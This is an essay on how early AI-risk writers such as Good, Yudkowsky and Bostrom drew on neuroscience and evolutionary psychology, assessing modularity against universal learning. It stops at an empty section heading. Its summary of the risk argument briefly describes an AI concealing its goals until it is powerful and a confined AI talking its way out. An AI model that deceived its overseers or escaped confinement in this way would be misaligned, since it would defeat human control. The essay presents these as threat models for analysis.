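# What early AI risk arguments took from cognitive science and neuroscience, and how it held up

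## The early arguments and what they borrowed from the study of minds

A small group of writers developed the early arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity between 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published an essay on machines smarter than people, and 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*. They had no advanced AI to examine, so they reasoned from cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, borrowing claims about how fast neurons fire, how human brains evolved and where human motives come from. AI has since developed along a route that some of them partly foresaw and others dismissed. We can now check the borrowed claims and ask how much of the case for worry depended on them.

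### The writers

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons active together, and on the surgeon Wilder Penfield's finding that electrically stimulating a small patch of cortex could block the recall of some words. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with robot-vision programs in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to estimate how much computing power would match a whole brain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, relied on Moravec's earlier hardware forecasts and on comparisons between people and other animals. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) combined Moravec's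 estimate with research on how regions of the cortex acquire their functions.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the least from the sciences of mind. His 1998 model of economic growth, summarised in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), borrows little more than the idea that computers could one day run copies of scanned human brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), probably took the most. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) built on the evolutionary psychology of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and its bibliography runs from colour vision to the evolution of primate brains. He admitted that more than once he had "compressed someone else's entire lifework into one sentence".

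These writers read one another. Vinge quoted Good at length. Bostrom used Moravec's figure and thanked Hanson for comments. In March 1998 he also told a mailing list that Moravec's paper was out. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since one writer's mistake about the brain could easily pass to the next.

### Four premises

The writers disagreed about a good deal, but most versions of the risk argument fit four premises:

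1. Human intelligence is no upper limit.
2. A machine could get past it quickly.
3. The machine's goals need not be ours.
4. People would then find the machine hard to stop.

If all four are true and somebody builds such a machine, the human future depends on whether its goals happen to leave room for people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) is perhaps the most compact statement of the argument. An AI could threaten people without malice, because they need scarce resources to live and it might have other uses for those resources.

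The main support for "no upper limit" came from evolution. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and it has had very little time to work on minds like ours. In 2002 Yudkowsky put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he thought was too short for selection to build complex new mental machinery. People would then be roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation. Yudkowsky and colleagues called humans "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization" and compared them to the first molecule that copied itself, which mattered because it came first, though it was probably bad at copying. Neuroscience supplied a physical argument, that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second while a computer chip performs billions of steps.

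This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the human level is a natural ceiling, but it doesn't show how far machines could exceed it. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would probably buy one that far surpassed those abilities, but he offered no calculation.

Good argued that machines would surpass us quickly because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". In 2013 Yudkowsky supported this idea by pointing to the limits of human brains. Humans invented agriculture, science and computers without ever being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level workings of their neural circuits, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents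 of all three. He also appealed to fossil ancestors. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that extra intelligence did not become exponentially harder for evolution to produce. His own footnote calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Vinge was more open about how thin the evidence was. He wrote "I have only analogies to point to" about what would follow the arrival of superhuman minds, and his analogy was the rise of humankind.

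The group also split over speed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one AI and its small team pull far ahead of everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the two sides' exchanges. Hanson expected the world economy to double somewhere between every month and every year, but he disputed that a single system would produce that growth. If he is right, many parties would see the change coming and have some chance to react, which weakens the risk argument but doesn't defeat it.

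The writers drew on evolutionary psychology for the premise about goals. If ambition, resentment and kindness are adaptations, then a machine without our ancestry has no particular reason to have any of them. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed as science fiction the robot that rebels out of "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status", and Yudkowsky had already classed selfishness as an evolved trait in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. But the same reasoning gives no grounds for expecting benevolence. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky warns that people who imagine themselves in a machine's place will usually reach a human answer that is wrong for the machine.

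So far this shows only that alien goals are possible, which even a sceptic could accept. When Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered list of the argument's steps, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found some of the other wording too full of jargon to judge (Caplan, 2016). To show that alien goals are likely, the writers needed a further claim about human values. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, what people ultimately want is extremely complicated, and introspection does not reveal the complication. A programmer who writes down a short list of fine-sounding goals will leave out things that matter without noticing.

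The premise that people could not stop the machine draws least on the study of minds. Good addressed it only briefly, writing that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought that no such machine would remain a tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he argued that its speed would defeat confinement. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers could surely, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Good had also estimated that computer pulses were about a million times faster than the brain's.

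The other early arguments in this section come from reasoning about incentives. An AI with dangerous goals would have reason to act harmless until it was powerful, since being destroyed would keep it from achieving them. Competition would keep developers going, and Bostrom expected that people would probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee that it was safe. Discoveries about neurons would do little to strengthen or weaken these arguments.

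### One working example

The early writers relied on the human case because humans were their only example of how a general intelligence behaves or what it takes to make one. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. Bostrom rated the AI of the 1970s at about the level of an insect. Good said near the start of his essay that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, or of human thought, or both.

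The human brain proved that a physical object can be generally intelligent. It also gave the writers something to measure and copy, and its peculiarities suggested what a mind with a different history might lack. But one example is not enough to tell which of its features are essential to intelligence and which are particular to primates. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. "Two points are not enough to draw a curve", he wrote of any general theory of minds, and at the time there was only one. He also called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He still had no second mind for comparison, so he, like anyone else, could only guess which human traits were essential and which were accidental.

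### How developers build AI now

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are built with deep learning, which means adjusting a large neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the network does well on a training objective. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer on.

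The smallest possible "network" has one weight and only multiplies its input by that weight. In this example, the weight starts at 0.5 and the input is 2, so the output is 1.0, but the right answer is 1.6. The training program measures the error, here the square of the gap, as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It then calculates how the error changes as the weight changes, which here is 2 × (1.0 − 1.6) × 2 = −2.4. The minus sign means that a higher weight would give a smaller error, so the program raises the weight by a small fraction of 2.4, say a twentieth, or 0.12. The weight is now 0.62, the output is 1.24, and the error has fallen to about 0.13.

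In practice, training adjusts billions of weights at a time, using an enormous number of examples. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight, starting from the output and working back through the layers. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, though it has scaled very well since.

In 1965, Good proposed artificial synapses whose strength would have a small chance of rising one step after a successful use and a small chance of falling one step after a period of disuse. Each synapse would change according to its own recent activity, as Hebb supposed that real ones do. This only superficially resembles backpropagation, which changes each weight according to its effect on the error of the whole network.

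Pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

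Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The early writers mostly counted operations per second, which measures how fast a machine runs. Training compute is the total number of operations, so a slower machine can reach the same total by running longer.

Engineers choose a network's layout, training data and objective, but nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. A fact about how the human mind is organised therefore matters to present-day AI only if engineers copy that organisation or training happens to produce something like it.

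### Three questions and four verdicts

A borrowed claim raises three questions: whether the science was right, whether it applied to machines, and whether the risk argument needs it. It is easy to forget the third question when the claim turns out to be false. Suppose an inspector tells a town to close its footbridge because steel loses its strength at forty years old. That is false, but the bolts have rusted through and the deck sags under a test load, so the town should still close the bridge. However, people who had heard only the inspector's reason had no grounds for believing him.

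With that in mind, there are four possible verdicts on a borrowed claim:

- *Borne out*: the evidence supports the claim, including for machines if the writers applied it to them.
- *Refuted*: the evidence shows that the claim is false, either of brains or of the machines to which the writers applied it.
- *Made irrelevant*: the claim may be true of brains but no longer bears on how people build AI.
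- *Undecided*: the evidence is too thin or too mixed to settle the matter.

Each verdict applies only to the claim, since the premise it supported may have other support. Good's theory of the cortex shows how a claim can become irrelevant without anyone refuting it. He supposed that a word or familiar phrase corresponds to a large number of neurons that are all active within the same half-second or less, and that smaller groups of them stay active for some seconds afterwards and help determine the next thought. Neuroscientists may yet find that he was roughly right, but a company can train a language model without knowing whether he was.

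## The claim that a mind is made of specialised parts

Modularity is the view that a mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, largely set by the genes. Of everything the early writers borrowed, it had the most direct consequences for engineers. If every mind has to be like this, engineers will have to work out what the parts of a general intelligence are and build them, rather than find one good principle and run it on a large computer. Yudkowsky argued for roughly this conclusion in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in a book in 2007. The idea also shaped his picture of the dangerous machine as a designed program that could inspect and improve its own parts.

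### Three versions of modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the word "module" famous in a 1983 book. He listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic way of breaking down, and he counted a system as modular if it had most of them to a fair degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he cared most about encapsulation. An encapsulated system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you measure them, so whatever computes their apparent length has no access to the measurement.

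Fodor, who did most to popularise the idea of mental modules, thought that the systems for perception and language were modules but that those for general thinking, such as forming beliefs and making plans, were not. He argued that anything a person knows might matter to what that person should believe next. In his example, botany could in principle bear on astronomy, if someone saw the connection. A module could not make use of such connections, because it is sealed off from most of what the person knows.

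The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who founded evolutionary psychology, extended modularity to the whole mind in 1992. Their modules are mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems of ancestral life, and they later put the number at hundreds or thousands. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) quotes some of their examples, including modules for face recognition, tool use, child care and sexual attraction. The best known is the cheater detector. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) describes it as a mechanism that takes in events in which somebody tries to get a benefit without giving what is due in return, and alerts the systems that deal with exploitation.

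Cosmides and Tooby argued that an all-purpose problem-solver would have too many possible actions to try. A creature that picks one of 100 actions each minute has 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes and a trillion after six, and most of them end badly. It therefore needs to know something in advance about the kind of problem it faces. A mechanism for one narrow kind of problem can have a lot of this knowledge built in, but a mechanism for every kind can have almost none.

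Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar view through engineering. In his theory, the "society of mind", large numbers of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone, combine into bigger agencies. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, gives the example of hearing that Mary gave Jack the book. The listener forms a picture of the scene, a sense of how the handover feels, a script for what usually happens when someone gives something, and guesses about both people's motives. Minsky thought a mind needs several such representations because each fails in some situations, and another can then take over. The parts in his theory differ in how they represent things and reason about them, so they need not each correspond to a problem our ancestors faced.

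Minsky also told AI researchers to "take our cue from biology rather than from physics". He thought the field was in trouble because researchers wanted to explain intelligence with as few assumptions as possible, whereas the brain's abilities come from "thousands of different, specialized sub-systems". Yudkowsky made the same complaint twelve years later.

### Yudkowsky's supersystem

Yudkowsky took his evolutionary biology from Cosmides and Tooby, but the parts he described are more like Minsky's. He divided the mind by internal function rather than proposing one module for each skill. He pointed out that the heart supplies oxygen to the body, which an animal needs to stay alive and not only to hunt. He thought intelligence was a "supersystem" of this kind, made of specialised subsystems that depend on one another and are not intelligent alone.

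His theory has five levels, each built on the one below:

1. *Code*, the programs and data structures, which correspond to neurons and their wiring.
2. *Sensory modalities*, systems such as vision that extract features from raw input and can also run in reverse to produce mental images.
3. *Concepts*, such as "red" or "light bulb", which the mind abstracts from experience and keeps.
4. *Thoughts*, temporary structures of concepts. The typical example is a sentence.
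5. *Deliberation*, the sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan and design.

To show how the levels work together, he asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, and estimated that this took less than a second. In that time his mind had picked out shape as the relevant feature of "triangular", turned a flat figure into a solid one, noticed that sharp glass cuts people, and rounded off the edges. He offered this as an illustration, not as evidence, of how much mental machinery may be needed to understand a two-word phrase.

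The symbolic AI of the time had none of that machinery. A typical program stored "lightbulb" as a bare token whose meaning was supposed to come from its links to other tokens. Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake, building a high level without the levels below it, the most debilitating in AI. He compared it to a team that doesn't know how a chip adds and so tries to list every sum, which would take eighteen billion billion entries for pairs of 32-bit numbers.

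Yudkowsky wanted programmers to supply the two lowest levels and the machine to learn its own concepts. People are born with visual circuitry that can make sense of a butterfly and remember the category, but they have to learn the concept itself. He expected that any butterfly concept a programmer wrote by hand would be poorer than a learned one. If an AI needed some ready-made concepts to get started, he wanted it to replace them with its own as early as possible. His blog post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (November 2008) also rejected the old symbolic systems, no matter how large a computer they ran on. *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* (MinibearRex, 2012) reproduces a summary of the post's main point, that logical and neural-network AI are just two of many possible designs.

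### "Physics envy"

Yudkowsky used the term "physics envy" for the search for a single simple process that would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motions of the planets. He thought most of AI's first fifty years had gone into this search. In his account, researchers would pick one fact about minds, such as that they work in parallel or make deductions, and promise that everything else would follow from it. When it didn't, they dropped the idea and moved on to another. His example was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered the technique valuable, but almost nobody reused it, as though the program had been a failed theory rather than a useful component.

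Neural networks were among his main targets. Their promoters had advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that they should have claimed an earthworm's brain at most, and that even this would have been wrong, given how complicated real neurons are. He suspected that researchers liked neural networks, search trees and evolutionary programs largely because these methods work on their own, without requiring anyone to build a memory system or a visual system first. He called them generically intelligent but not generally intelligent, and thought they might be useful tools in the early stages of a real AI. In 2008 he still made fun of people who presented neural networks as revolutionary after thirty years without real AI, though he added that the thirty years proved nothing in particular.

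Part of this criticism is right. Brains and neural networks are both parallel, but sharing one feature with a brain does not give a machine the brain's abilities. However, a bad argument for a method is not evidence against the method. Yudkowsky's conclusion that standalone methods would never be enough needed a further argument about what intelligence requires, which he took from evolution.

### From evolved parts to designed parts

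The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection builds complicated adaptations out of many interdependent parts.
2. Human intelligence is one of these adaptations.
3. So human intelligence depends on a large store of specialised machinery, which all normal people share.
4. So a designed general intelligence will need a comparable store of machinery, and its designers will have to put much of it there.

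Yudkowsky supported the first three steps with a calculation about eyes. Suppose an eye needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of the population. The chance of being born with all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. Selection can hardly improve an organ that almost nobody has in full, so the genes for a complicated organ have to become nearly universal. He concluded that AI researchers should pay little attention to what makes one person cleverer than another and study the much greater complexity that separates any person from an amoeba.

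The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Colombo (2013), in *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate*, distinguishes how a mind is organised from where that organisation came from. The argument about eyes is about origins. It explains how genes come to carry the plan for a complicated organ, but a machine has no genes to recombine, and the parts of its mind might not come from a plan.

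In Yudkowsky's own example, an adult's concept of a butterfly is rich and detailed, yet neither evolution nor any programmer put it there. If learning can produce complicated concepts, perhaps it can also produce complicated machinery for vision or planning. Yudkowsky made an exception for the sensory modalities, which he thought programmers could specify directly. But he also wrote that the human versions grow from an initial pattern and a "self-wiring algorithm", with help from regular features of the environment. On that description, the genes contain much less information than the finished modality. An engineer might then need to write only the starting pattern and the wiring rule, and the system could learn the rest from data.

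He did not present the step as a deduction. He granted that engineers may depart from evolution's methods, but asked whether doing so would be wise. He thought that an AI could begin as a primitive general intelligence and become complicated later, the reverse of the human order. But he insisted that even a primitive mind would need the right set of subsystems. He also admitted that some of the brain's design may be an accident. For example, human thought may rely so heavily on the senses partly because the sensory tissue was already there and already using energy.

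His warning against throwing parts away still stands, and he had a good case for it. Evidence from brain damage suggests that the brain's machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a designer who left it out because an AI seemed not to need it might lose a general ability without noticing. The warning is sensible for someone copying and simplifying the brain's design, but it has less force for someone who trains a network on a task and measures its performance, because a missing ability will often show up in the results.

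Yudkowsky also cited the long record of failed projects built on a single idea. He conceded that "we tried it and it didn't work" is too general an argument, since people had also tried and failed to build intelligence that did not walk on two legs. A competing explanation was that the methods were sound but the computers were too small. Yudkowsky mocked this explanation in his story about the team that can't add, where some "hopeful futurists" blame the failure of Artificial Addition on inadequate computing power. Yet in the same paper he wrote that neural networks could learn any problem whose difficulty was low enough "relative to available computing power", by which he meant problems where small changes lead steadily towards a solution. That qualification left open how far the methods would go on computers thousands or millions of times faster, and general learning methods have since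 advanced a great deal.

Engineers may still need to build in some structure. Minsky observed that even a seemingly neutral network contains an assumption about which things count as similar. The disagreement is about how much structure engineers must supply and how specific it has to be, and the arithmetic about the eye can't settle that.

### The dispute among psychologists

Even if the fourth step were sound, it would need the third, and psychologists have never agreed that the human mind is modular.

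The evidence for Fodor's limited version is mixed. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people who saw a single flash while hearing two beeps reported two flashes, which counts against the idea that vision uses only its own information. In another, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence later mentioned an axle and "peel" when it mentioned an orange, so the meaning of the sentence seems to affect what people hear. But some of the apparent counterevidence has not held up. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which suggested that effort changes what people see. The difference disappeared in a later experiment, when participants were told to report only how far away the target looked.

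Brain imaging has also weakened the idea that each module has its own region of the brain. The patch of cortex that researchers once thought was reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds. However, two functions could share tissue and still be distinct.

The case for a mind that is modular throughout is weaker. It rests mainly on the premise that specialised mechanisms solve ancestral problems faster and more reliably than general ones. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. There is also little direct evidence. Patients who reason badly about social exchange, which the cheater detector is supposed to handle, tend to have other social impairments too. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability, although modules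 that shared components would produce the same pattern. The Encyclopedia's entry, revised in 2025, concludes that compelling general arguments for the view are hard to find.

Pietraszewski and Wertz think the whole debate is a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. At the intentional level there is a person who believes, wants and decides. At the functional level there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at the implementational level there are neurons. These levels do not compete, just as the taste of vanilla does not compete with the structure of the vanilla molecule. They argue that Fodor's encapsulation makes sense only at the intentional level, because it requires a central self from which the module is cut off. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no such self and every mechanism has access only to its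 own inputs. Evolutionary psychologists used "module" to mean a mechanism with a function. In this sense it is "boringly axiomatic" that an evolved mind consists of modules and their by-products, and Pietraszewski and Wertz would rather drop the word "module".

Egeland replies that many people on both sides were arguing about something more definite, domain specificity, which is whether each mechanism handles only a narrow range of information. This is a factual question, and the theory of natural selection does not answer it. He illustrates this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. With a few further assumptions, one can derive a rule for when animals will evolve to help their relatives, but nobody can derive a mind full of narrowly specialised mechanisms. He also points out that Pietraszewski and Wertz use "modularity" in both senses.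 They call it a trivial consequence of Darwin's theory, then say that evolutionary psychologists soon find "domain-general" designs inadequate, which is not a trivial claim. Egeland seems to be right about this, and clarifying the word does not settle whether the mind's mechanisms are domain-specific.

Others object to the terms of the debate. In Cognition and Culture's *'The Shape of Thought' Book Club*, H. Clark Barrett, who wrote the book on evolutionary psychology under discussion, says that Fodor's modules are logically neat but that the mind is about as likely to fit them as it is to resemble "a cube of quartz". Some developmental psychologists go further and reject the idea that the mind is a set of computations shaped by adaptation. In *How Deep Do We Have to Go to Rehabilitate Evolutionary Psychology?*, Moore, Witherington and colleagues (2022) say they consider this idea incompatible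 with taking development seriously.

The verdict on modularity as a claim about people is therefore *undecided*, at least in the strong form that Egeland has in mind. The weak form is probably true, but engineers can't work out from it what to build. A trained neural network may also end up with different mechanisms for different jobs without anyone having designed them. Pietraszewski and Wertz say that AI researchers who work on real-world problems find that they must account for many different functions. That may well be so, but a system can need many functions without a programmer having to write each one.

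### What the claim predicted

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) gave perhaps the plainest forecast, although a little after the period of the early writers. His law holds that any mental program gains its intelligence in one area at the cost of stupidity elsewhere. He argued that there could be "no master algorithm for general intelligence", and that none would appear just because computers became large enough. He expected engineers to make progress by building narrow programs, which he called idiot savants, and bundling them so that one covered for another's weaknesses. Much of the work would be connecting the programs, since they would store information in different forms and somebody would have to write the translations and decide which program overruled which.

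Minsky argued that a capable machine would have to combine numerical networks with symbolic systems and have some way of managing them. He wrote that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well" and that purely symbolic systems could not handle loose analogies.

Yudkowsky's forecast was less piecemeal than Tooby's. He expected designers to plan a set of subsystems from the start to work together, and the resulting system to be crude at first but general. The builders would need a detailed theory of what each part did, and he advised them to assume that the problem was always harder and deeper than it looked. A project with the right theory might get far ahead of projects without it. Hanson, who thought accumulated knowledge mattered more than design, doubted this.

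If modularity holds for machines, AI should advance one skill at a time, and improving a system's translation should not also improve its programming. Larger computers should help only a little until somebody finds the missing parts. Developers should also be able to say what the main parts of their systems do, because they wrote them.

If a mind is made of specialised parts, motives are another part that an AI's builders would have to add. Tooby wrote that the AIs of 2015 had at most trivial motivations, and that giving them desires and the power to act on those desires would be a deliberate and insane step. The danger he foresaw was that people would use the technology to dominate others.

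## The rival claim that one learning method can produce a mind

Universal learning is the view that one general learning method produces most mental abilities from experience. If it is right, engineers have much less to design than Tooby or Yudkowsky thought. They would need a good learning method, a network large enough to run it on and plenty of data. Any specialised machinery the system needs would form during training. Good held a version of this view in 1965, long before anyone could test it.

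### Good's neural machine

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", partly for engineering reasons. An ordinary computer that had to find the word most closely associated with several given words would need to store a long list of associations for each word in its vocabulary and then slowly compare the lists. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs. Giving every word its own artificial neuron, with a wire to every other, would be very expensive, and most of the equipment would be idle at any moment.

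Good preferred to spread each word over many neurons and let each neuron take part in many words. He compared this to a filing system that gives each index term a random pattern of holes. Each document has a card punched with the overlapping patterns of all its terms. The number of possible patterns on a card is greatest when about half the positions are punched. To reach that level with 20 terms per card, each term needs about a thirtieth of the positions. By analogy, a word might occupy a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, though Good admitted that this was not much better than a guess.

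Good's version of Hebb's theory explains how such a network gets from one thought to the next. While one of Hebb's large groups of neurons, or "cell assemblies", is active, it reduces activity in the rest of the cortex. Its more tightly connected parts, which Good called subassemblies, stay active after the whole assembly stops, typically for about ten seconds. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and the next assembly to become active depends on the senses, the current assembly and the subassemblies left over from recent ones.

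Good's example was a man reciting the digits of pi from memory. Suppose he has one assembly for each digit. After 415926 comes 5, but the last 6 isn't enough to determine this, because other digits follow 6 elsewhere in pi. The earlier digits have left active subassemblies that fade at different rates. Those still active record which digits came before and in what order, and together they determine that 5 comes next.

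A language model also chooses its next word based on the words before it, though by a different mechanism. Good's better guess was that the designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, since the network would "largely take care of it" if they chose its settings well and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. He was not certain that the machine had to work this way, and he expected an ordinary computer to assist it. But his forecast of vast neural circuitry is *borne out*, and so is his guess about meaning, since developers do not write a theory of semantics into a language model.

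### How uniform is the cortex?

Neuroscientists later provided a more direct argument for universal learning. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that neurons in the touch area of a cat's cortex form vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that local circuits like these process signals in a similar way throughout the cortex. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his view that the motor cortex has "nothing intrinsically motor" about it, and that the sensory cortex is no more sensory by nature. On this account, an area's function depends largely on what it is connected to.

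Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who took up brain theory, popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He called Mountcastle's article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and concluded that every region of the cortex runs a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar kind of processing. The difference matters if you want to build a mind by copying one piece of cortex many times, because similar circuits might still need different settings, which the genes might supply.

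The cortex also looks less uniform than it did in 1978. The standard diagram of its circuitry comes from the primary visual cortex, an extreme case with very densely packed cells and sharply distinct layers (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015, *Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit*). *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2019) reports differences even between two sensory areas. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* defends a single repeated circuit but limits the theory to sensory cortex, because there is good evidence that frontal cortex computes something else.

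Some of these differences appear before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* maps more than 18 million cells from the fetal cortex and finds a sharp boundary between the first two visual areas by week 20 of pregnancy, before the fetus has seen anything. So the cortex does not start as a blank, uniform sheet. It could still learn by the same rule everywhere, since one rule can adjust quite different circuits.

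### The rewired ferrets

One way to test this is to send signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which passes sound signals on to the cortex, and destroyed one of the normal targets of fibres from the eyes. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers left the connections from there to the auditory cortex intact, so the auditory cortex now received visual signals.

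When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them stripes at different angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to one angle, and neighbouring neurons mostly respond best to similar angles. The rewired auditory cortex had developed the same arrangement, and its cells were as selective as those in normal visual cortex. Stripes produced no measurable response in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets.

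But the new map was cruder. Normal visual cortex contains "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle turns through its whole range. Sharma and colleagues counted about 4.5 pinwheels per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in the rewired cortex. The rewired cortex also had larger and less regularly spaced patches of cells that preferred one angle. Its longer internal connections had become more like those in visual cortex but still partly resembled those in auditory cortex.

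A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, explains the design. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained each ferret to go left when it saw a light with the normal side and right when it heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced activity in its auditory cortex as sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

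The ferrets were using their auditory cortex to respond to the light, since destroying it took away most of their ability to do so. But Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think neuroscientists have read too much into the result. Noticing a light takes only signal detection, which auditory cortex does already, and nobody showed that the ferrets used their new map of angles for anything. The original researchers had themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Nobody knows whether the same surgery would work with prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

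This is a good objection to the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything, but it is weaker support for modularity. If sight and hearing can share an operation, at least the early stages of vision don't need a mechanism that evolved for vision alone.

Dean, Corrado and Shlens, who worked at Google, were similarly cautious in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012). They found the evidence for a single algorithm fairly good in the primary sensory areas and weaker for language and planning. They also noted that several different learning methods, when trained on sensory data, produce features much like those in sensory cortex. So finding such features in a brain, or in a rewired part of one, does not show which learning method produced them, or whether there is only one.

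### Cannell's case against modularity

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) used this evidence to argue against the early risk writers. He published the essay on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, and argued that the site's founding essays, which took their psychology from Cosmides and Tooby, depended on the wrong theory of the brain. In Cannell's view, the genes supply only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience.

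One of his arguments is that genes can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons but not in a large brain, which has vastly more connections and not much more genetic information to describe them. Evolution therefore has to build big regions by repeating simple patterns. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but its starting design need not be more complicated than that of a smaller region.

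He also had to explain why the same functions appear in the same parts of nearly everyone's brain, which he admitted seems to favour modularity. His answer was that people start with similar wiring and then have similar experiences, and that the functions move when the input changes. Besides the ferrets, he cited blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. He proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, coordinate all these regions by learning to route information between them.

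A reader commented on the essay that many newborn mammals can already do complicated things, that damage to particular brain regions causes particular disabilities, and that the neural networks of the time needed enormous sets of examples. Cannell overstated the evidence from rewiring when he answered that it was decisive, at least for the cortex. Makin and Krakauer argue that activity in a blind person's visual cortex may come from connections that sighted people also have in a weaker form, so it need not mean that the region has learned a new kind of computation. Cannell also took the finding that many learning methods reproduce cortical features as proof that the brain uses one method, but this finding makes it harder to identify which method the brain uses.

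His predictions about AI were much better. He expected progress to come from general learning methods on fast hardware, and a system's abilities to depend mainly on its training. "The data is what matters", he wrote, and he concluded that controlling the training was the most natural way to control the result. He also thought the success of deep learning favoured Hanson in his debate with Yudkowsky, because it suggested that superintelligence would owe more to accumulated content and computing power than to new designs.

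### Are face-recognition mechanisms innate?

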